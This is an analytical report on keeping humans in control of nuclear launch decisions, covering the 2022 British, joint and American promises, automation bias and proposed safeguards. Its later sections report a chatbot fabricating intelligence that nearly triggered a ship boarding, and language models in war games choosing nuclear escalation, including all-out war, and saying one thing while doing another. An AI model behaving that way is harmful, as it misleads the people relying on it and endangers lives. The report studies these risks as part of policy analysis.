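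### Leaders who trust machines more than people

In another footnote, the commission acknowledged that leaders might want automation because they trust machines more than their own subordinates to carry out a launch order. It thought a political agreement was unlikely to change such leaders' minds.

If being sure of obedience adds two points to a leader's payoff from automating, whatever the rival does, automating would be worth 5 if the rival restrains and 4 if it automates. Restraining would be worth 4 if the rival also restrains and 1 if it automates, so the leader would automate in both cases. Mutual automation would be worth as much to this leader as mutual restraint, so the leader would gain nothing from even an enforceable agreement.

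The commission had doubts about Russia and China, the two countries it most wanted to persuade. It wrote that Russia had installed a dead hand "to automate nuclear launch authorization". This goes further than the public evidence about the system, called Perimeter, since most accounts say that officers in a bunker make the final decision. Chinese participants in unofficial talks with American experts had hesitated to say that China would make an equivalent promise. But Chinese experts had also taken an active part in talks on the safety of military AI, and the commission thought this might show interest in official talks. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

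The commission thought that even if an agreement did not persuade some leaders, offering one would at least expose their behaviour as irresponsible. Condemnation could in theory discourage them from automating launch decisions. But because nobody can see whether a country has done so, the condemnation would fall on governments that refused to promise not to automate, and miss any that made the promise and secretly broke it.

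## What did the United States, Britain and France promise in 2022?

In 2022 the three governments promised, in three differently worded documents, to keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons. In June Britain promised to keep its weapons under "human political control" however it used AI. In July all three promised human control and involvement in the actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In October the United States repeated most of that wording in its Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) and extended it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. All three texts rule out letting a machine decide on a launch by itself. The July and October texts also cover actions before and after the decision, but the governments have not fully explained which of those actions are critical.

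### A joint statement, then an invasion

On January 3, 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had in 1985. These five countries are the nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. Their leaders did not mention AI. The NPT Review Conference, the periodic meeting of the treaty's parties, had been due to open that week, but the pandemic had delayed it until August.

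Wan writes in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February ended any chance of building on this show of unity. By the summer, the three Western nuclear powers wanted to present themselves as responsible owners of nuclear weapons, in contrast to Russia.

### Britain: "human political control"

In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This one-sentence promise appears in the summary and again in a section on deterrence, which also strongly encourages other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The strategy is mostly about adopting AI quickly. Quin (2022), the minister for defence procurement, announced it to Parliament in a written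 statement on June 15 as a plan to modernise the armed forces and "secure our military edge".

The promise does not rule out using AI in the nuclear forces. The ministry thought AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but might also make miscalculation less likely through better modelling and better-informed decisions. It did not describe any particular use of AI in the nuclear forces. Saltini (2023) found in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that British official documents insist on human political control but do not explore how the nuclear forces might adopt AI.

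The word "political" suggests that an elected leader must be in control, not just any human. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, a defence minister later told the House of Lords that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, but would not discuss command and control in detail.

However, British prime ministers leave sealed instructions for their submarine commanders, so political control can't require a politician to decide at the time of launch. A future government could argue that a machine following a prime minister's instructions would also be under political control. The phrase "at all times" makes this a strained reading, but the text doesn't exclude it.

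The UK Ministry of Defence's companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), published on the same day, contains no nuclear promise. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows this to mean setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand instead of supervising it in real time. Its example is a ship's defences against hypersonic weapons, which may have to open fire faster than a person could react. By that standard, a leader who set the conditions for an automatic nuclear launch would count as sufficiently involved. Britain therefore needed the separate sentence on nuclear weapons, even though it is short and leaves much undefined.

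### The joint paper: informing and executing

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the Review Conference dated July 29, 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

This is the seventh of nine measures for reducing nuclear risk, and the paper also lists five on disarmament and arms control. The other risk measures include not keeping nuclear weapons targeted at any state's territory, setting up secure communication channels between capitals, and giving leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. The three governments offered them as measures the conference might endorse.

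The paper doesn't mention AI. The promise is therefore broader than one about AI, because it also covers fixed-rule software and technology that nobody has invented yet. But it is also harder to interpret, because computers have helped inform nuclear decisions since the 1950s.

The three governments described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not claiming to give anything up. If existing practice already met the promise, then the promise allows everything the three countries had automated by 2022, including software that merges data from warning sensors.

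The promise was a bigger change for France. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, had said in an April 2019 speech on military AI that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control, but she was describing a position on weapons in general. *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Fayet, 2023) found no official French document that directly addressed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Most of the officials responsible for deterrence regarded it as a "non-subject", either because they thought AI was too dangerous to discuss or because they thought NC3 was so sensitive that AI would never enter it.

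General Pierre Réal had come closer to the question in a 2019 paper he wrote as a student at France's college for senior officers. He argued that French doctrine could not accept an AI that carried out an entire nuclear mission without human supervision, whatever other powers did. He also welcomed any help AI could give in analysing an attack and presenting the situation to the country's leaders. The joint paper is compatible with both views, although nothing suggests that he influenced it.

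### The United States: a human "in the loop"

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in late October 2022, the United States promised that it would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on unintended launches. The department argues that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation, and that the forces are set up to withstand a first attack. The United States can launch while an attack is under way but doesn't rely on doing so. This is almost the opposite of Lowther and McGiffin's case for an automated system. If the United States has time to wait, it gives up little by keeping a person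 in the process.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had asked for this review to state that only humans, not an "AI-enabled or autonomous system", would authorise nuclear use. The department's sentence doesn't mention either kind of system, but it covers more of the process than authorisation.

The promise also sets a stricter standard than the United States applies to conventional weapons, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) points out. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

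Only the American text mentions ending nuclear use. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, but a president could recall bombers or cancel strikes that have not yet begun, and under the American promise a person would have to be involved in that too. This matters because an enemy who could make a computer call off a retaliation would not need to destroy the missiles. Read literally, the promise would also prevent software from halting a nuclear strike by itself, even a mistaken one.

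### The wording compared

| | Britain, June | Joint paper, July | United States, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "human political control" | "human control and involvement" | a human "in the loop" |
| What it applies to | Nuclear weapons, "at all times" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | The same |
| Whose decisions | Not stated | "sovereign decisions" | The president's |
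| Starting or ending nuclear use | Not stated | "employment" | Both |
| Does the promise mention AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Appeal to other states | Encourages a similar commitment | Offered for the conference to endorse | None in the sentence |

The three descriptions of the human role differ in meaning. A supervisor on the loop, who can only stop a launch order, has some control and is certainly involved, so this arrangement might satisfy the joint paper. It would not satisfy the American text if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, but the department put that phrase in quotation marks and did not define it in the text.

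"Sovereign decisions" may simply be a way to cover three countries with different procedures. The American reference to the president is more exact. But if a president gave commanders advance authority to launch, as happened in the Cold War, a launch one of them ordered would not obviously be the president's decision.

### What could a machine still do?

Under all three promises, a machine could not decide to use nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is a harder case, because a machine would detect an attack and release an order that the president had approved in advance. The commission's wording didn't clearly exclude this, but the joint paper and the American review exclude it much more clearly. Detecting an attack is surely critical to informing the decision, and releasing the order is surely critical to executing it, so a person would have to be involved in both steps.

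A system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter might still satisfy the promise. In most accounts of Perimeter, officers in a bunker made the final decision, so a human would be in the loop when the order went out, even if those officers knew very little.

The promises clearly allow machines to keep informing decisions. The British text places no limit on this, as long as political control remains. The other two texts require human involvement where the information is critical. The American warning system already includes it, because analysts interpret the sensor data and officers confer before anyone calls the president. The most natural reading is that sending a computer's warning straight to the president, without anybody checking it, would break the promises. A defender of such a system could reply that the president's own involvement meets the requirement.

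None of the texts mentions software that recommends a response. Britain's promise permits it. Under the other two, it probably counts as informing the decision, so a person would have to be involved, but it might be enough for the president to choose from the software's list of options. French plans for conventional command support this lenient reading. According to Fayet, software would suggest options in order of priority and the commander would choose, which the armed forces regard as having a human in the loop.

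In the ethical principles attached to its companion policy, the British ministry acknowledged that using AI to sort and filter what decision-makers see may complicate human control. The principles apply to every military use of AI, presumably including nuclear ones. They require that people understand a system's outputs well enough for their role and that someone be responsible for each part of the system.

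The wording about execution can't be taken quite literally. A computer guides a missile to its target without human involvement, and few actions are more critical to carrying out a launch decision, but the governments obviously did not intend to ban guidance systems. They may have thought that execution ends when the missile leaves, or that it was enough for humans to choose the target and fire. Software that reassigned missiles to new targets after others had failed would be a harder case, because it would change what those missiles hit after the president had given the order.

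### What "critical" leaves open

All these cases depend on what "critical" means. In 2025, SIPRI found that neither nuclear-armed states nor other states had fully specified which actions must remain under human control.

At least three readings are possible:

- An action is critical if a mistake in it could cause a wrongful launch or prevent a valid one. This would include most warning software, much of the communications network and the programs that draw up options.
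- An action is critical if it is one of the main steps in the procedure, such as confirming an attack, choosing a response, or sending and authenticating the order. Machines could then do the detailed work between those steps.
- An action is critical if the government says so. The promise would then restrict nothing that the government wanted to automate.

The second reading best fits existing practice, and therefore the claim that the policy was long-standing, but it protects less than it seems to. In June 1980 a faulty chip put random twos into a message that NORAD, the missile-warning command, sent out to check its lines, and bomber crews started their engines as a result. Under the second reading, assembling that message would probably not have counted as a critical action.

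It also isn't clear that any of the three promises would stop a computer from raising the alert level by itself, which is how Klare thought a "flash war" could start. Raising the alert level prepares forces for war, but it doesn't inform the president's decision and may come before there is any decision to execute.

The governments had some reason to be vague, because a list of the actions humans perform would help an enemy find the weak points in a command system. Britain has long refused to discuss such details. The three governments could still have said in general terms whether the promise covers recommendations or changes in alert level. Fayet thought further declarations were necessary to clarify, "at least between allies", what using AI in the nuclear domain means.

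### Why Russia and China did not join

Russia could hardly have signed the joint paper, because the three governments use the first paragraph to condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" against Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", and to call on Russia to return to the principles of the January statement.

China's absence is harder to explain, and no public source gives a definite reason. The Department of Defense complained in its review that, despite consistent efforts, it had made little progress in talks with China on strategic stability and crisis management. China was also in dispute with the United States, Britain and France at the conference. Its delegation called the Australian, British and American plan for nuclear-powered submarines a "flagrant violation" of the treaty's purpose and condemned NATO's practice of basing American nuclear weapons in allied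 countries.

The paper gave China another reason not to sign. In it, the three governments called on other states to stop producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, at a time when China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. Wan reports that analysts thought a similar passage was removed from the conference's draft agreement because China would not accept it. China could therefore have refused to sign even if it agreed with what the paper said about human control.

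The three governments included the sentence on human control in a longer paper. This made it easy for allies to adopt, but also tied it to a dispute about Ukraine and to older disagreements about arms control. The list of signatories is therefore very weak evidence of what Russia and China thought of automating a launch. It is unclear whether the three governments ever offered Russia and China the sentence by itself.

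### Legal standing

None of the three texts is legally binding. The British strategy is a policy paper from a ministry, which planned to revise it after two years. Parliament received it but did not have to approve it. The NPR is declaratory policy, so a later president can change it without asking Congress. In 1987 Congress passed a law requiring a human decision for some missile defences, but no such law backed the 2022 promise on nuclear launch.

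A working paper for an NPT conference politically commits only its sponsors. The promise would have carried more weight if the conference had endorsed it, but the conference endorsed nothing of substance. On the last day, Russia alone blocked the final document after other states rejected the changes it wanted to passages on Ukraine. Wan's summary of the risk-reduction measures in that document includes regular talks on nuclear doctrine, arrangements for managing crises and low alert levels, but not human control of launch decisions. So even without Russia's objection, the promise might not have become a commitment of the whole conference.

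### How people reacted

The promises attracted little attention. In June, Computer Weekly's *MoD sets out strategy to develop military AI with private sector* led with the Ministry of Defence's plans to work with industry. In *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the technology trade body techUK welcomed the priority given to research and an extra £1.1 billion for defence research and development over four years.

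Parliament was more interested in autonomous weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a question to the government that September about what "context-appropriate human involvement" would mean in practice for officers. It would have been just as reasonable to ask the same about "human political control". Saltini found that British public debate on automation in nuclear decisions was very limited compared with that on autonomous weapons.

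At the Review Conference, many states without nuclear weapons distrusted talk of risk reduction because they thought it distracted from the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. The draft final document stated that reducing risk was no substitute for disarmament. A promise about who would decide to use the weapons did not address that complaint.

American arms-control advocates had other priorities too. *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (Kimball, 2022) criticised the review for endorsing new warheads and for keeping the option of using nuclear weapons first, which President Biden had earlier pledged to move away from. Kimball directed the Arms Control Association, which had arranged the 2020 meeting where experts urged the commission to insist on human control of nuclear decisions, but his analysis did not mention that the United States had now promised this.

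## Does a human in the loop keep the decision human?

The main criticism of the 2022 promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is that a person can give the launch order after software has determined most of what that person knows. Software may affect which reports reach the president, how likely an attack appears and which responses are on the list. A president who then picks one of those responses has still kept every promise. There is good evidence that people defer to machines, but weaker evidence about how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis, and very little public information about its present use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

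In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, imagines the extreme case, in which a fully automated chain starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader is technically in the loop and in political control, but can base a decision only on what the system supplied.

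### A crisis in which everyone keeps the promises

In this hypothetical crisis, the United States is already fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed rival. People carry out all three checks in the American warning procedure: they judge whether an attack is plausible, consult two kinds of sensor, and hold a conference of officers. At any one check of the sensors, a well-informed analyst would put the chance that a nuclear attack is under way at one in 100,000. As in the earlier example, each sensor gives a false alarm on one check in 10,000.

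1. An intelligence analyst asks a chatbot what the rival's recent movements mean. It wrongly concludes that the rival has taken warheads out of storage. The analyst puts this in a report, which commanders read.
2. The next day, a third country launches a satellite from an unfamiliar site. Developers trained the infrared and radar software on the same simulated attacks, and both programs classify the rocket as a missile.
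3. The warning system treats the two alarms as independent and displays a 99.9% chance of attack. In fact the two programs always fail together, so the correct figure is about 9%.
4. The duty officers ask whether an attack makes sense. They remember the report about the warheads and confirm the warning. Everyone in the emergency conference sees the same assessment.
5. Decision-support software ranks the prepared plans by how many American missiles each would save from destruction. It shows the president the top three. All of them are launches, because waiting saves no missiles.
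6. The president has six minutes and chooses the smallest of the three. The crews authenticate the order and fire.

An elected leader made the decision, as Britain's wording requires. People also helped inform the decision and carry it out, so on a natural reading the crisis meets the terms of the American promise and the joint paper too.

The outcome depended more on the software than on the president. Most people who saw a 99.9% chance of attack and three ways to respond would pick one of the three, so another president would probably have done the same. If the software had displayed 9%, the same president would probably have waited.

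The story depends on several failures happening at once, and the president could still have refused. American submarines would have survived a real attack, so waiting was reasonable even though it was not on the list. But none of the promises requires the list to include waiting.

### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a machine fails to report and to act on reports that are wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students carried out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about two-thirds followed it, even though accurate gauges in front of them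 contradicted it. In a related simulator study of professional pilots, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument confirmed, so experience gave little protection.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn report a much larger experiment with a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to AI might make them defer to it more, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not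 teach anyone about AI.

Newer studies suggest that language models have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people spending less and less time checking a model's answers and relying on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that the agreeable way chatbots talk to users gives them false confidence and keeps them within their preconceptions. This effect resembles the failure of VRYAN, the KGB program whose assessments reinforced what Soviet leaders already feared.

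None of these experiments put anyone in charge of nuclear weapons. A president would have far more reason than a student to be careful, but would have only minutes to decide and no gauges of their own to check. A system that had been right for years would also be harder to distrust than the new Soviet satellites were for Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report produced with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to CNN's four unnamed sources, as summarised in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo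 manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material, and its answer wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command.

Commanders treated the AI-generated report like any other. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at a special operations command, while The Maritime Executive credits officials who took a closer look at the report. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. One unnamed source said the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led only to a serious diplomatic dispute.

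No nuclear forces were involved, and there is no evidence that the chatbot was part of NC3. Still, the incident closely resembles the first step of the invented crisis. A human was in the loop at every stage, and no machine had authority to act. The formatting probably made matters worse, because readers have no reason to check a report that looks like all the others.

People found the mistake because they had time to ask where the claim had come from. A president responding to a missile warning would not have that time. But intelligence about a rival's intentions usually builds up over days or weeks, so officials can check it before a missile warning arrives.

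IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate these failures. They also wanted an inquiry into reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data for a strike on Minab, Iran. They argued that intelligence reports should contain no AI errors, particularly if the reports could prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the armed forces had no shared guidelines for catching AI errors when selecting targets.

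### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the invented crisis, software also recommended the response. Researchers have tested what language models choose in such situations, and the results depend heavily on how the test is set up.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

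At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's choices, but according to the main text they were accidents. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

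Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won 75% of them. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained.

But the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them an unpredictable risk-taker, rather than advisers. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

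*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a real country. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, the country faced a crisis and the model had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

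The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, which makes about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, including the different models, the scoring and the opponent who kept escalating. Neither figure is a fixed property of AI, so a government couldn't rely on either when deciding whether to buy a system.

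A model's advice often changed when it was asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five. A leader who asks once has a 40% chance of getting that advice, probably with a fluent justification, and cannot tell that the model would usually have recommended something else.

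Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than officials would have been. They cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Their format also left out responses a good adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information. The automation-bias studies suggest that a leader might defer to a model's advice, but neither experiment included a leader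 who read the advice and then decided.

### How much AI is in nuclear command now?

Little is public about AI in nuclear command and control apart from US Strategic Command's work on decision-support tools and the long-standing software that merges warning data. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

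Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI is already entering parts of the "nuclear enterprise", including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The term is much broader than nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), since it also covers the weapons, their maintenance and the organisations that support them. Williams's examples of use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the article names no nuclear system that contains AI.

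CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo "hinted" at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. The memo came to light during a dispute in which the Pentagon told its forces to remove the company's technology within six months. Use in "nuclear weapons" could range from planning maintenance to analysing warnings, so this doesn't establish that a modern AI system helps inform a president's launch decision.

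AI may influence that decision even if no one installs it in NC3. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Defense Department aims to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting. Those personnel presumably include the people who assess whether a rival is preparing for war. It is unclear whether the American promise covers their work, because an intelligence report written weeks before a crisis may not count as "critical to informing" the president's decision.

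### The case for a narrow promise

People make serious mistakes without AI, as they did in the false alarm of November 1979. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people for a strike that killed more than 150, apparently the one in Minab that the senators asked about. The two accounts may be compatible, since people are responsible for keeping a targeting system's data up to date. It would be unfair to compare a leader who trusts a faulty machine with one who never makes mistakes.

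AI might also catch false alarms, as several experts hoped before 2022. Lin doubts it would have caught the best-known one. He thinks an AI system that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the training scenario for a real attack, because realistic training data contain everything a real attack would produce. But the sensors had detected nothing, so an AI system connected directly to them would have had the same evidence as the officers. One that read only the warning computer's output would have failed as Lin predicts, so the benefit depends on where the data come from.

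The best defence of the promises is that even a weak human check is better than none. If a president would reject only one false recommendation in five, requiring the president's approval would still prevent a fifth of the mistaken launches. It would also rule out the worst design, in which a machine launches missiles on its own. But the benefit could disappear if designers accepted a less reliable warning system because they expected a person to catch its mistakes. The promises are worth keeping, but they need rules about the information that reaches the person.

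### Making human control operational

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in whether governments should restrain themselves or agree on rules with each other. Lin favours self-restraint. He thinks agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems are very unlikely because nobody could verify them. Satellites can photograph a missile silo under construction, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a government could disguise the code's purpose.

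Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to two kinds of use he discusses: predicting when parts will fail and recommending what to do in a crisis.

| Condition | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Recommending a response to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | Nothing close |
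| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes | No |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | If designers ensure it |
| Someone can contain the worst failure | Yes | Not after a missile launch |

Lin doesn't say how many conditions a use must meet, because the conditions measure different things, but the more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is. The list separates the easy cases from the hard ones well. It is less useful for early warning, which meets only some of the conditions. A government would also be judging its own systems against the list.

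He also suggests that governments promise "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", since these phrases at least draw attention to what the human is supposed to do. The second phrase is risky to copy, because the Pentagon's rule for conventional weapons uses it and still allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself. Adding it to the American nuclear promise would strengthen that promise only if the requirement for a human in the loop stayed in place.

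Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, updated for AI. These are regular, independent examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that testing could establish this, and that human judgment was central. She argues that these assumptions may no longer hold. A review could find problems that a public promise would leave undetected, such as satellite and radar software that share training data. Because a review can stay secret, it is easier for a government to accept, but a secret review would do little to reassure a rival.

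The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls instead for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Unlike a secret review, an agreement could reassure rivals, but only if they believed the other side was complying, so Lin's objection about verification applies here too.

Some safeguards would be useful even if no other country adopted them. Each of these would have changed the invented crisis or the incident with the Chinese ship:

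- Intelligence reports state which claims came from AI and whether a person has checked them against the original sources.
- At least one officer reads the raw sensor data and records a judgment before seeing the software's estimate.
- Any list of responses includes waiting, along with what would survive if the president waited.
- If a model gives advice, the system asks it several times and shows how often the answers differed.

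Human checks on the software's work take time, and a president who plans to launch before the enemy's warheads land has almost none. Lin therefore argues that governments should judge the risks of AI together with the forces it helps to control. If the United States gave up its silo-based missiles, it would not have to launch on warning, and the president could wait for those checks.

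## Why did the restraint meet so little resistance?

Few people objected when the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, probably mainly because the three governments gave up almost nothing they wanted. The promises matched what they already did and left them free to use AI in warning systems and decision support. Several other explanations are plausible but hard to test. One of them, that leaders refuse to share the authority to launch, fits badly with what American presidents did during the Cold War.

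More than one explanation could be true. The table lists what one would expect to find if each of them mattered.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The promise restated existing policy and cost nothing | Officials accept it without a fight but resist promises that would cost them something |
| Leaders guard their authority to launch | They refuse to give it to other people as well as to machines |
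| Commanders want nuclear forces to be predictable | They opposed automated launch before that was official policy |
| No company or armed service stood to gain from automated launch | Nobody lobbied for it |
| Survivable forces made speed less valuable | Interest in automation rises when a state's forces or leaders become easier to destroy |
| Films and near-misses had made the danger familiar | Officials and the public see the danger without prompting |
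| The promise left warning and decision support open to AI | Objections start when a limit seems to reach those uses |

### What the promise cost

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, two former officials recall how the American promise came about. Chris McGuire, formerly of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, suggested ruling out AI for nuclear launch decisions while at the White House in mid-2021. He remembers that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do such a thing. By his account, the promise got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry". Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, recalls that nuclear specialists were busy with Russia, China, and late and expensive modernisation programmes, and did not see what AI changed.

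Vaddi also says that the people who drafted and approved the review wanted it to deal with AI, so the sentence may have been less accidental than McGuire suggests. Neither man describes anyone arguing against the promise, though both favoured it and were speaking years later.

A statement that nobody can verify can still meet resistance. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first would also be such a statement, and the United States has never made it. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, mentions strong objections to such a promise, including the value of ambiguity and the effect on allies. The 2022 review kept the option of first use. Officials fought for that option because they wanted it, but nobody in the department seems to have wanted an automated launch.

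Governments were sometimes slow to agree even when they had little to give up. According to Vaddi, the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar but simpler statement from China, which came in November 2024. McGuire describes China as rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. If China had no plans to automate a launch, the statement ruled out nothing it wanted to do, but a government can dislike making any promise about its nuclear weapons.

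### Military value

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Lamberth, reviews attempts since ancient times to limit weapons and examines why some succeeded. They distinguish how much states want a limit from how workable it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually counts for more. They have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than chemical ones, because nothing else gives them the same advantage. Most have given up using chemical weapons, even though these slow an enemy by forcing its soldiers to fight in gas masks.

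Workable limits tend to draw a simple line, such as "no gas", that states can respect in practice. They are also easier to keep if few states have to agree and each can see what the others are doing.

A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch does well by most of these standards. An accidental nuclear war is about as horrible as anything anyone can imagine, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the line is simple. The rule also came before anyone in the three countries depended on an automated launch system. CNAS points out that this makes a limit easier to accept, although states may also hesitate to give up a technology before they know what it is worth.

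Autonomous conventional weapons are a good comparison, because they raise similar worries about machines and killing but have obvious military uses. The United States has opposed a ban on them, as the commission advised. McGuire's explanation is that the country will need fully autonomous weapons at some point, so refusing them all would probably not be militarily viable. The Pentagon had accepted the limit on nuclear launches with little resistance. But by March 2026 it had barred the AI company Anthropic's model from use because the company would not allow it to be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

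Britain made a similar distinction in June 2022. It promised human political control of its nuclear weapons and, on the same day, published a policy that lets a ship's defences open fire faster than a person could react. France is a less useful comparison because its armed forces minister had already spoken against fully autonomous weapons in general.

Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automated launch could make a nuclear threat more effective, so it could be useful to some states. But they also found that an automated threat made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat did, so a state that tried it might face a better-armed opponent.

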